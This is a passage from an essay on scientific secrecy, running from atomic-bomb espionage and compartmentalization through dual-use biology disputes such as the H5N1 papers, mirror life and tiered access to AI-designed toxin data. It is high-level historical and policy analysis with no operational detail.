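The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord follows, arrives at the upper figure of two years mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned about it from the Americans in August 1945. This assumes that they would not have thought of it themselves in the meantime. German and British physicists both thought of it within about a year of Turner. Soviet physicists had not done so after nearly three years, but for much of that time their country was fighting for survival and their project had low priority.

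A shortage of uranium may also have limited how much the stolen information helped. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, and in 1943 the Soviet Union had only a couple of tonnes. Kurchatov estimated that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. If the project was waiting for uranium, learning a design secret six months earlier would not have brought the bomb forward by the same amount.

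The Smyth Report gave the Soviets little new information, because they had already stolen much of what it contained. They used it mainly to check their spies' reports, which were not always reliable. One new detail concerned reactor poisoning, the effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. A running reactor produces substances that absorb neutrons and can shut it down. Officials had meant to keep this effect out of the report, but a sentence about it appeared in the first release. They removed it before the second.

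Within a few months, Soviet readers had compared the two versions sentence by sentence and found the one that had been removed. They might have overlooked it in the original, but its removal showed them that it was important.

From cases like these, Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British projects between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow about two months after the committee finished its work, which fits the lower limit. Plutonium fits the upper limit if the count starts in early 1941, when Seaborg's group isolated the element. If the count starts with Turner's paper in May 1940, the leak took almost three years. The estimate also comes almost entirely from one very successful spy service. Ord acknowledges that this success may have had unusual causes, such as the appeal of communism to educated people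 in the West, though he expects spying to remain effective.

### Whether outsiders could design a bomb

Scientists without spies could also try to work out the secrets from public sources. The nine University of Pennsylvania physicists tried this in a series of seminars in 1945. The army insisted on removing their section on bomb design, which suggests that some of their guesses were good. But no official told them which ones, so they could not know whether their design would have worked.

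The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons, ran a more careful test in the 1960s. In the Nth Country Experiment, it asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb that would give a small country military influence. Three took part, two at a time, using only public information. When they needed an experiment, they described it on paper, and the laboratory's experts calculated its result. In less than three years they designed a plutonium bomb that the laboratory judged would probably have worked.

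The result is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep the principles of bomb design from capable physicists for long, at least by the 1960s. It is weaker evidence about 1945. The participants knew that such bombs worked, had two more decades of published physics to draw on, and did not have to make anything.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. From interviews with weapon designers and the history of national projects, they concluded that a new group cannot copy a bomb from documents alone and has to redo much of the work. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, the skill could fade, and nuclear weapons would to some extent be "uninvented".

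The two findings are compatible. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a design on paper and did not have to do the practical work, where tacit knowledge matters most, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about working weapons. The findings would support different policies only if a government had to choose between guarding documents and watching people. If tacit knowledge is decisive, a stolen blueprint helps another country less than it might appear to, and an experienced designer who changes sides helps it more. Fuchs is a difficult case for either view because he supplied both documents and firsthand understanding of the work.

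The dates of the first tests, which Ord adapts from an earlier table by Bostrom, give a rough idea of how long the remaining work took.

| Country | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First fusion (hydrogen) bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 1 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
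| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took seven years after 1945 to test its own bomb. France, whose physicists were among the leaders in April 1939, took fifteen. Missing information cannot explain most of these delays. Each country also had to decide to build a bomb, find the money and uranium, build the plants and train people to run them.

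The Soviet Union had done all of this by the time it turned to fusion, and its 1953 test came only a year after the American one. That somewhat understates the gap, because most of the test's energy came from fission, and the first true Soviet fusion bomb followed in 1955. Even a three-year gap is shorter than the gap for the fission bomb, although by then the Atomic Energy Act had made American weapons research secret as soon as it was done.

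## What secrecy cost

Like the Germans, American physicists at first missed the need for fast neutrons. They did not learn of it until 1941, partly because of secrecy.

### The report in Briggs's safe

The MAUD committee turned the memorandum by Frisch and Peierls into a plan. In a draft report of July 1941, it estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, and that such a bomb could be ready in about two years and carried by existing aircraft. The British sent their minutes and reports to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American Uranium Committee, and received almost no comment.

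In late August Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar. He visited Briggs in Washington. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Britain's Early Input* (2014) quotes his recollection that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man had put the reports in his safe". Oliphant then told the committee to work only on the bomb. Samuel Allison, a new member, was surprised that Briggs had not kept the committee informed.

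OSTI's *The MAUD Report* shows that Vannevar Bush received a copy of the draft in July through an American office in London, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that his deputy, James Conant, saw it too. The government therefore already knew of the report when Oliphant brought the news, contrary to the popular version of the story. Briggs had hidden it from scientists who could have used it, but not from the officials who controlled the money. Those officials had doubts of their own. In September Conant said he had argued for shelving uranium research until the war was over, according to the museum's *Moving Forward* (2014).

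Briggs could block the report only because it was secret. If the British had published it, Allison could have read it in a library, though so could the Germans. Defenders of secrecy can fairly blame Briggs personally, because his committee existed to judge such evidence and hiding it from the members protected nothing. Oliphant remedied the problem by speaking frankly to the Americans, but this broke the rules, and he was told he was out of order.

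Szilard thought the Americans should have come up with the idea of a small uranium-235 bomb themselves. In notes for a *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), he explained that from the autumn of 1940 officials prohibited groups working on related uranium problems from exchanging views freely. He and Fermi were studying fission at Columbia, where Harold Urey was studying how to separate uranium-235. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements but did not realise that separated uranium would make a small bomb. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, worked this out.

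The dates weaken this explanation. Frisch and Peierls finished their memorandum in March 1940, about six months before the American ban, while Fermi and Urey could still talk freely. In June 1940 the Columbia physicists were concentrating on slow neutrons, as Smyth records, because they wanted a working reactor. They had already missed the idea, and the ban then made the mistake harder to correct.

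### Eighteen months

On 10 December 1945, Szilard told a Senate committee that keeping scientists apart had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, according to Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. He thought that if the Americans had understood the possibilities of uranium-235 in the autumn of 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

An estimate of eighteen months is hard to justify from this example. The British supplied the missing idea by the middle of 1941, about nine months after the Americans could have had it, according to Szilard. The rest of the delay must have had other causes, and his 1944 notes suggest what they were. He complained of too little money before 1942 and of four months wasted on an engineering firm that the scientists considered unsuitable. The Chicago laboratory also lacked authority to buy its own materials.

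Szilard traced these troubles to what he called "the exclusion principle", by which officials gave authority to people who knew only what others told them. He was complaining mainly about rank, since a scientist could know everything about a reactor and still have no power to order the uranium for it. Ord's figures support the complaint about money, with the government spending about $15 million in the first three years of its program and $1.8 billion in the next three.

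Szilard also predicted that physicists who knew more about one another's work would invent better ways to separate uranium. The centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning them, proved about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Wartime teams abandoned it, but small groups made it work after the war using techniques that had long been available. Ord thinks the wartime teams failed because they settled on a basic design too early. More open discussion might have exposed that mistake, but Ord does not attribute it to secrecy.

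A second missed improvement fits Szilard's complaint better. Each of the American separation processes worked best at a different stage of enrichment, but the project's managers realised only very late in the war that they should run the processes in series. Someone who knew about only one process could hardly have suggested combining them.

Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Princeton, saw how much a visitor could contribute when the head of his group sent him to Chicago to learn about each team's problems. By his account in *Los Alamos From Below*, one scientist described a problem his team had worked on for three months, Feynman suggested another approach, and the man solved it in half an hour.

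Groves thought compartmentalization kept people to their own tasks, but he allowed exceptions when the work required them, which is a reasonable answer to such stories. The exceptions included Feynman's visit and Oppenheimer's weekly colloquium at Los Alamos. Feynman also recalled a colleague there explaining to new arrivals everything theorists had worked out about the bomb. This openness was risky, because the spy Klaus Fuchs worked in the same laboratory.

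Neither Szilard nor Groves could test his claim, but we can calculate how much secrecy had to slow a rival to be worth the delay. The Americans needed about 78 months from the discovery of fission to the bomb. If secrecy caused all eighteen months of Szilard's delay, they could have finished in 60, so it made the project 30% longer. It improved the American position in a race only if it lengthened a rival's project by more than 30%, or about 14 months for a rival who would otherwise need four years. If secrecy caused only the nine months before the British intervened, it had to delay the same rival by more than about six months.

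### Uranium stored too close together

Secrecy also put workers in danger at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the project enriched uranium. Enough enriched uranium in one place can accidentally start a chain reaction, and the radiation can kill people nearby even without a bomb-like explosion. Because water slows neutrons, a solution can become dangerous with much less uranium than a bomb needs.

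Many workers could not have known this. In *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2006), Wilcox, a chemist at the Y-12 plant, recalled that employees had to call uranium "Tuballoy" or risk prison. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, inspected the site and reported unsafe storage. Los Alamos then sent Feynman, who found the situation even worse. Segrè had noticed large numbers of boxes in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through walls.

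Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman* recounts that officials told Feynman not to tell the plant's employees about the danger. He answered, as his superiors had advised, that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the employees knew. The officials relented, and he taught the staff what to avoid, including the practice of wheeling glass containers of uranium solution around the site.

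Other accounts support much of this. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that Feynman helped the engineers calculate how to store material without starting an accidental reaction. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, which draws on a biography by James Gleick, describes drums in potentially unsafe arrangements in several buildings. The evidence for the order to keep employees ignorant is Feynman's own story, and none of these accounts reports an accident.

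Secrecy kept the staff who moved and stored the uranium from seeing the risk, though haste may have been why the storerooms were full. Groves's defenders could point out that the rules yielded as soon as an expert insisted, but the staff had been handling the uranium before he arrived and could not ask about a danger they had never heard of.

Some medical knowledge also stayed secret after the war. A newspaper editorial, preserved with Leviero's article in Szilard's papers, discussed a University of Rochester report on the project's medical research. Groves had censored the report before its release. The scientists could say that they knew how much radiation would kill a person, but they could not give the amount. A military planner could have used that number, but so could a doctor trying to protect patients or workers.

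### Who could debate the bomb's use

In the spring of 1945 some of the project's scientists began to question how the government would use the bomb. In March Szilard argued in a memorandum for Roosevelt that atomic weapons would matter far more after the war than during it. Einstein asked Roosevelt to see Szilard, as CERN Courier recounts, but the president died in April. In June the Franck committee warned that the American monopoly would be short and urged the government to give Japan proper warning before using the bomb.

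In July Szilard drafted a petition to ask President Truman not to use atomic bombs in the war unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists signed it, most of them at the project's Chicago laboratory. Officials never delivered it to Truman.

The signatories already knew about the bomb and sent the petition through official channels, where their superiors held it up, so secrecy does not explain that failure. Szilard had also asked Edward Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but nobody did. Los Alamos had the project's freest scientific discussions, yet when Teller consulted Oppenheimer, its director, Oppenheimer told him that politicians in Washington were already considering the question and that the laboratory's scientists should stay out of it.

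The timing made matters worse. The final petition is dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test and twenty days before Hiroshima, so even a sympathetic official would have had little time to organise a serious discussion of it.

A survey of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory shows what a wider debate might have contributed.

| Preferred course | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb militarily to bring about surrender with few Allied casualties | 15% |
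| Have the military demonstrate it in Japan, then use it as a weapon if Japan did not surrender | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States before Japanese representatives | 26% |
| Use it only in a public demonstration | 11% |
| Do not use it in combat, and keep it secret | 2% |

About 83% of the scientists surveyed favoured a demonstration of some kind. But at least 61% would have accepted military use, either immediately or after a failed demonstration, so the survey does not show that most of them opposed dropping the bomb on Japan.

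Secrecy had a much clearer effect on people outside the project. Most members of Congress and nearly all citizens could not debate the bomb because they did not know it existed. In January 1944, according to OSTI, Szilard told Bush that the public would not understand the power of atomic weapons unless someone used them in the war. By the summer of 1945, however, he was trying to prevent their use.

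The government could reply that a public debate would have warned Japan, and that a small committee under Secretary of War Stimson discussed the question with advice from four leading scientists. This is a strong argument for secrecy before Hiroshima, but it does not justify keeping the petition secret afterwards. Officials began to declassify it only in 1957, and it first appeared in full in 1963. More than three-quarters of Americans surveyed in December 1945 approved of the bombing, but few could have known about the petition.

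Groves also used security rules against his critics. In June 1943 security officers recommended that he stop watching Szilard, but he ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". In July 1945 he wrote to Lord Cherwell in Britain, looking for evidence to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard had been so careful about security that he was almost rude.

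### Planning for international control

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which covers 1944 to 1951, argues that secrecy distorted American plans after the war for bringing atomic energy under international control. Its best example is Groves's prediction, which Truman accepted, that the United States would keep its atomic monopoly for a long time. Groves relied partly on a secret Allied effort to buy up uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 controlled 97% of the world's output.

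Bush and Conant had advised Stimson in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But secrecy rules hindered them and Szilard from challenging Groves, and members of the public trusted Groves because they assumed he had the best secret information. Scientists at a conference in Denver expected other countries to need three to five years, and their forecast appeared beside Leviero's report. The Soviet test of 1949 proved them right.

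Secrecy also misled the army's planners. In January 1946 military staff chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would need 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. The United States had about seven at the end of that year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, complained that Groves was withholding intelligence from them. If even they lacked basic facts, officials preparing to negotiate could hardly judge the value of the American lead.

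Still, Groves did not control all the planning. He tried to have his own advisers replace the consultants who were preparing a proposal for the State Department, and nearly succeeded. The consultants, who included Oppenheimer, completed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan in March 1946. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant, while individual countries kept control of peaceful research and power stations. Experts with access to the secrets could therefore produce a detailed and ambitious plan.

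Political support for such a plan was already falling. In February 1946 news of Soviet atomic spies alarmed the public. Some of the reports may have come from Groves, although Zaidi and Dafoe consider the FBI another possible source. Scientists also became less willing to support international control as rumours spread that Congress would investigate them. But the spying was real, so secrecy was not the only reason for the loss of trust.

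Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American proposal, then changed the plan. He wanted to remove the veto that the Soviet Union could use in the Security Council and to punish violators swiftly. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States disclosed comparable information. Henry Wallace, now secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both.

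In December 1946 ten countries voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe do not think less secrecy in Washington would have saved it. Stalin had committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, while many American officials wanted the weapon to counter the Soviet army. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that Groves told senators inspectors would have to go "into every man's house". Inspections thorough enough to reassure one country would also have shown it where to attack the other.

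Another explanation for the failure of the Baruch Plan places less weight on secrecy. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), hold that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Baruch's terms support this view, since the United States would have kept its bombs through the early stages. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that secrecy can help negotiators make concessions that voters would punish, as in Richard Nixon's approach to China. Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence shows that secrecy led to bad forecasts and poor military planning, but not that it prevented an agreement.

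The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also damaged trust with Britain. It barred American officials from sharing restricted nuclear information with any foreign country, including Britain, which had supplied the MAUD report. Esposito finds no technical cooperation between the two countries until 1948 and very little until 1955. The Americans passed the law before they knew about Fuchs's spying, which later gave them a reason to distrust the British.

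The restriction did not keep all the wartime physics from Britain. Anthony French, a young member of the British team at Los Alamos, attended Fermi's lectures on neutron physics there in 1945. By June 1947 he had written up the whole course, including the part on chain reactions, which American officials kept secret until 1962. James Chadwick, who had led the British team, had a copy.

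## Biology: publishing research on dangerous pathogens

Biologists have faced versions of the 1939 dispute since 1974, and they have more often tried to hold back experiments than papers. They had a further reason for caution, because a microbe can escape from a laboratory and spread even if nobody publishes anything about it, while Szilard's neutron counts could do harm only if someone used them.

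### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

In 1973 biologists began joining DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the letter as a call for an international moratorium.

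Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere observed the pause. The pause had several advantages over Szilard's plan. The people asking for it were leaders of the field who would have to stop their own work, and they asked in public, so everyone knew who had agreed. A laboratory that broke the pause could not easily claim credit, because publishing the result would reveal what it had done.

A pause on experiments can also be effective when a few laboratories don't comply. If ten laboratories each run the same small risk of an accident and nine of them stop, the danger falls by about nine-tenths. Secrecy requires all ten to comply, because a single laboratory can make the information public by publishing it.

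The pause was meant to last only until scientists could meet. On 24 February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 journalists, gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*, they were excited about uses such as making insulin in bacteria, but terrified of creating diseases that could infect laboratory workers and the public. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety measures for experiments judged riskier. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia credits the meeting with producing the safety guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976.

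The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they thought the subject would cause alarm and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed the convention and sent scientists to the meeting, but it was planning secret weapons work with the techniques discussed there. The reference article *Asilomar Conference* reports that some participants had wanted an explicit ban on such weapons. It argues that by treating the problem as a technical one, the organisers made scientists the natural people to solve it.

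This narrow agenda probably made agreement easier. A biologist who fears an accident wants rival laboratories to know exactly what is dangerous and how to contain it, so openness makes the research safer. Openness and safety can conflict when the danger is a deliberate attack, and Asilomar gave biologists no procedure for that case.

The 1976 guidelines lasted much longer than the pause. NIH did not propose replacing them until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy covering all biological hazards, not just recombinant DNA.

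### Two papers on bird flu

The anthrax letters sent to American politicians and news organisations in 2001 made the deliberate misuse of biology harder to ignore. In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council recommended a system for reviewing sensitive biology research, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) as an adviser. The board was to watch for what it called dual-use research of concern, meaning work whose results "could be directly misapplied by others to pose a threat" to public health, agriculture, the environment or security.

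In an early case, scientists published their reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus in 2005. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) traces the debate over such research to a sentence the scientists added late in revision, which said that the work's fundamental purpose was to protect public health. Critics of later experiments asked whether benefits of this kind were real or had been claimed only to justify the work.

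The board's hardest case came in the autumn of 2011. By then H5N1, a bird flu virus, had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each made altered forms that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

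In December the board recommended that both journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would help someone repeat the work. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board wanted to warn the world that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus without giving anyone the means to make one. Selected scientists would still receive the full papers, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The recommendation was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and the journals held the papers. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the board was worried about accidental release as well as terrorism. Leaving out details might have kept other laboratories from repeating the experiments, but it could not make the two that had already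 done them safer.

The plan resembled Szilard's scheme for passing manuscripts among friendly laboratories, but it had to serve far more people. Flu surveillance depends on hospitals, veterinary services and laboratories in many countries, including those where the virus circulates. Suppose each recipient has a 99.9% chance of keeping the details secret. The chance that nobody leaks them is then 90% with 100 recipients and 37% with 1,000.

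The board was asking the journals to rely on a system for deciding who could see the restricted details, but nobody had built one. There were also legal obstacles. American export rules exempt research that its authors intend to publish openly, so a paper with restricted details might have needed licences before foreign scientists could read it.

### The board changes its mind

Board members first explained their decision publicly in early February 2012, as The Hindu's *Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers* (2012) reported. Later that month the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers and public health officials, who heard unpublished data and favoured eventually publishing the papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

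The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members read the new versions of the papers, questioned both scientists, and received a classified security briefing and unpublished information about the virus in nature. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

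The majority thought the changes described in Fouchier's paper did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that the paper could help someone misuse the research in the near future. The minority worried less about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less dangerous strains.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the results to help health officials recognise dangerous viruses in the field and choose strains for vaccines. It feared that withholding them would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on. The minority replied that natural viruses might evolve differently, and that focusing too much on the changes seen in the laboratory could distract people from more important ones. It also doubted that existing surveillance could spot a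 new strain before it had spread.

A simple calculation shows why this second disagreement mattered so much. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a natural flu pandemic, *s* the share of its harm that officials could prevent by using the published details, and *d* the amount by which publication raises the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic that is equally bad. Publication reduces the expected harm if

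*q* × *s* > *d*

If *q* is 3% and *s* is 1%, both invented figures, publication is worthwhile as long as it raises the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic by less than about 1 in 3,300. If the details would prevent only a tenth as much harm, the limit falls to about 1 in 33,000. The board could not measure *s* or *d*, so careful, well-informed members could reach opposite conclusions.

Kawaoka believed that a better understanding of the public health benefits had swayed the board. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he said his group had been able to explain how close circulating viruses already were to one that could spread between mammals. If he was right, part of the danger already existed in nature, and withholding the studies would not remove it. But Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained in a letter to the government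 that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce a vote for publication. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right because the meeting was closed and some of the evidence was secret.

The board's rule was also much looser than Szilard's, which had required certainty that a paper would do no harm. The board favoured publication when the risk was in doubt. It supported unrestricted publication unless information could be directly misused to pose a significant and near-term risk, or the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify.

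*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The restriction had lasted about half a year. The board still wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them, and members on both sides of the 12–6 vote called such a system critical.

### The export licence and the researchers' pause

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to apply for an export licence, because it treated sending his manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology. He applied under protest, since he thought the exemption for basic research covered his work. The government later granted the licence, as *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) recounts. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed it, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether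 he had.

The export licence was the strongest legal control in the affair, because the Dutch government claimed the power to stop a scientist from sending a paper abroad, while the American board could only advise. But export law is poorly suited to judging dangerous science. It controls whether information crosses a border, so it would have applied to Fouchier's manuscript even if every scientist who read it could be trusted, and it gave the Dutch no authority over Kawaoka's.

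Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that might make H5N1 more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review the rules. The pause lasted until January 2013, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government issued new policies the following month.

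The 2012 pause is better evidence than the 1939 debate that rival scientists can agree to wait, because the people with the most to lose signed first and in public. However, the two most important results already existed, so the pause's leaders were not giving up credit for a discovery they expected to make soon. They also promised to pause for only 60 days, and governments might have stopped the work if they had refused.

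### A toxin with no known antidote

In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of California's public health department tried a narrower kind of secrecy by describing a toxin but withholding its genetic sequence. They reported in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism, a paralysing disease, made what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, which no available antitoxin appeared able to neutralise. They withheld the sequence after consulting US government agencies, and the journal's editors agreed.

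The case for withholding the toxin's sequence was unusually clear. Doctors needed to know that the toxin existed, but few needed its sequence to treat a patient. The reason for secrecy would also disappear once there was an effective antitoxin, whereas Szilard and Weisskopf had never specified an end to their plan.

The secrecy ended sooner than expected because the toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed. Government laboratories found that it was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin could neutralise it. The sequence was public by 2015. Withholding it did little harm, but made it harder for outside specialists to check the original claim that had led to the secrecy.

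### American policy since 2024

The bird flu dispute convinced the board that review should begin before a manuscript is finished. It urged institutions to identify dangerous work early, when they could still change or refuse an experiment. The US government has followed that advice by attaching conditions to research funding. In 2014 it paused funding for some experiments on influenza and related threats, and it lifted the pause in 2017 after adopting a new review system.

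The COVID-19 pandemic led to demands for stricter rules on gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. Critics pointed to American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the disease was first identified. In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that would require special review for more experiments, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The same article reports that the policy was narrower than an earlier proposal.

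Universities prepared to start applying the new rules on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace them within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. In the same executive order, he called for an immediate end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. The 120-day deadline passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH and wanted tighter controls, told Reason (2025) that this was very disappointing.

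The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that might produce such an outcome can receive funding only after an independent panel reviews it. The policy also bans funding for work in countries of concern, or with people and institutions of concern abroad.

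A scientist whose project unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. Breaking the rules can mean losing federal research money for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories are mostly outside the ban, but the government encourages them to set up equivalent reviews and is considering further rules or legislation.

The policy relies mainly on persuasion to influence what is published. It says journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing potentially dangerous work. Funding agencies can require scientists to manage risky information, but the policy gives the government no general power to block a paper's publication. It tries to stop scientists from using public money to make certain dangerous organisms, whereas the Atomic Energy Act controls information.

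The policy draws a similar line for computational research. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even if that work designs new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to create the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor AI in biology without banning its use in hazardous projects. The exemption for computational work protects a good deal of harmless research. But if the design is the hard part, the rules take effect too late.

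Scientists disagreed about how strict the policy would be. The American Society for Microbiology objected that its broad categories could hinder responses to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that prevents illness. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted tighter control, but even he thought the wording left room for anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

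In late November 2026 researchers still did not know which reading would prevail. Agencies had been due to issue guidance within 120 days, by 17 November, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the NIH guidance as pending. Eighteen months after the executive order, projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous remained paused, and the scientists running them did not know whether the government would eventually consider the work dangerous.

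### Stopping before the work exists: mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to stop a line of research at a much earlier stage, warning in *Science* against creating mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins in all known organisms are built almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA use right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

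Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. They feared that immune systems, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, might fail to detect one, and that natural predators might be unable to control it. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with their warning. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not fund attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real.

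Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves, which made the warning more credible. They had better conditions for agreement than physicists in 1939 because nobody was close to making a mirror cell, no company depended on selling them and no government was known to want them as a weapon. The signatories also did not ask chemists to give up individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

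The obvious objection to the public warning about mirror bacteria is that it drew attention to a danger few people had considered. In Bostrom's terms, the scientists who issued it created an attention hazard to avoid a development hazard. They could defend this choice because creating a mirror bacterium would take skilled teams years, and those teams could hardly avoid the work without knowing why they should. Privately warning a few laboratories would have left the next generation of researchers uninformed. The same openness would be much harder to defend if one person could build the organism in a few weeks.

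Chemists also objected that nobody had shown a mirror bacterium could survive and spread in the wild. Szilard's 1934 patent illustrated the same difficulty with assuming the worst. The mirror-life scientists had a stronger basis for concern than Szilard did, since they could reason from how immune systems are known to work, but they could not test their central claim without making the organism. Their recommendation not to make it has little downside as long as useful research can continue without the organism. By July 2026 the US government had adopted the main part of the recommendation, classifying the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research.

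### Tiered access for AI-designed toxins

In October 2025 a study in *Science* used something like the restricted channel that NSABB had wanted in 2012. In a project led by Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues examined the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software missed many of the new versions. They did not make any of the proteins, so they did not know how many would have been harmful.

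Before publishing, the team told the government and the software's makers about the weakness, and worked with the makers on repairs. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The paper described the weakness and how much the repairs had helped, but left out the sensitive data and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds this material. Applicants must explain who they are and what they intend to do with it, and reviewers decide which level of material they may have. This system, called tiered access, lets everybody read a summary but gives the dangerous details only to vetted people.

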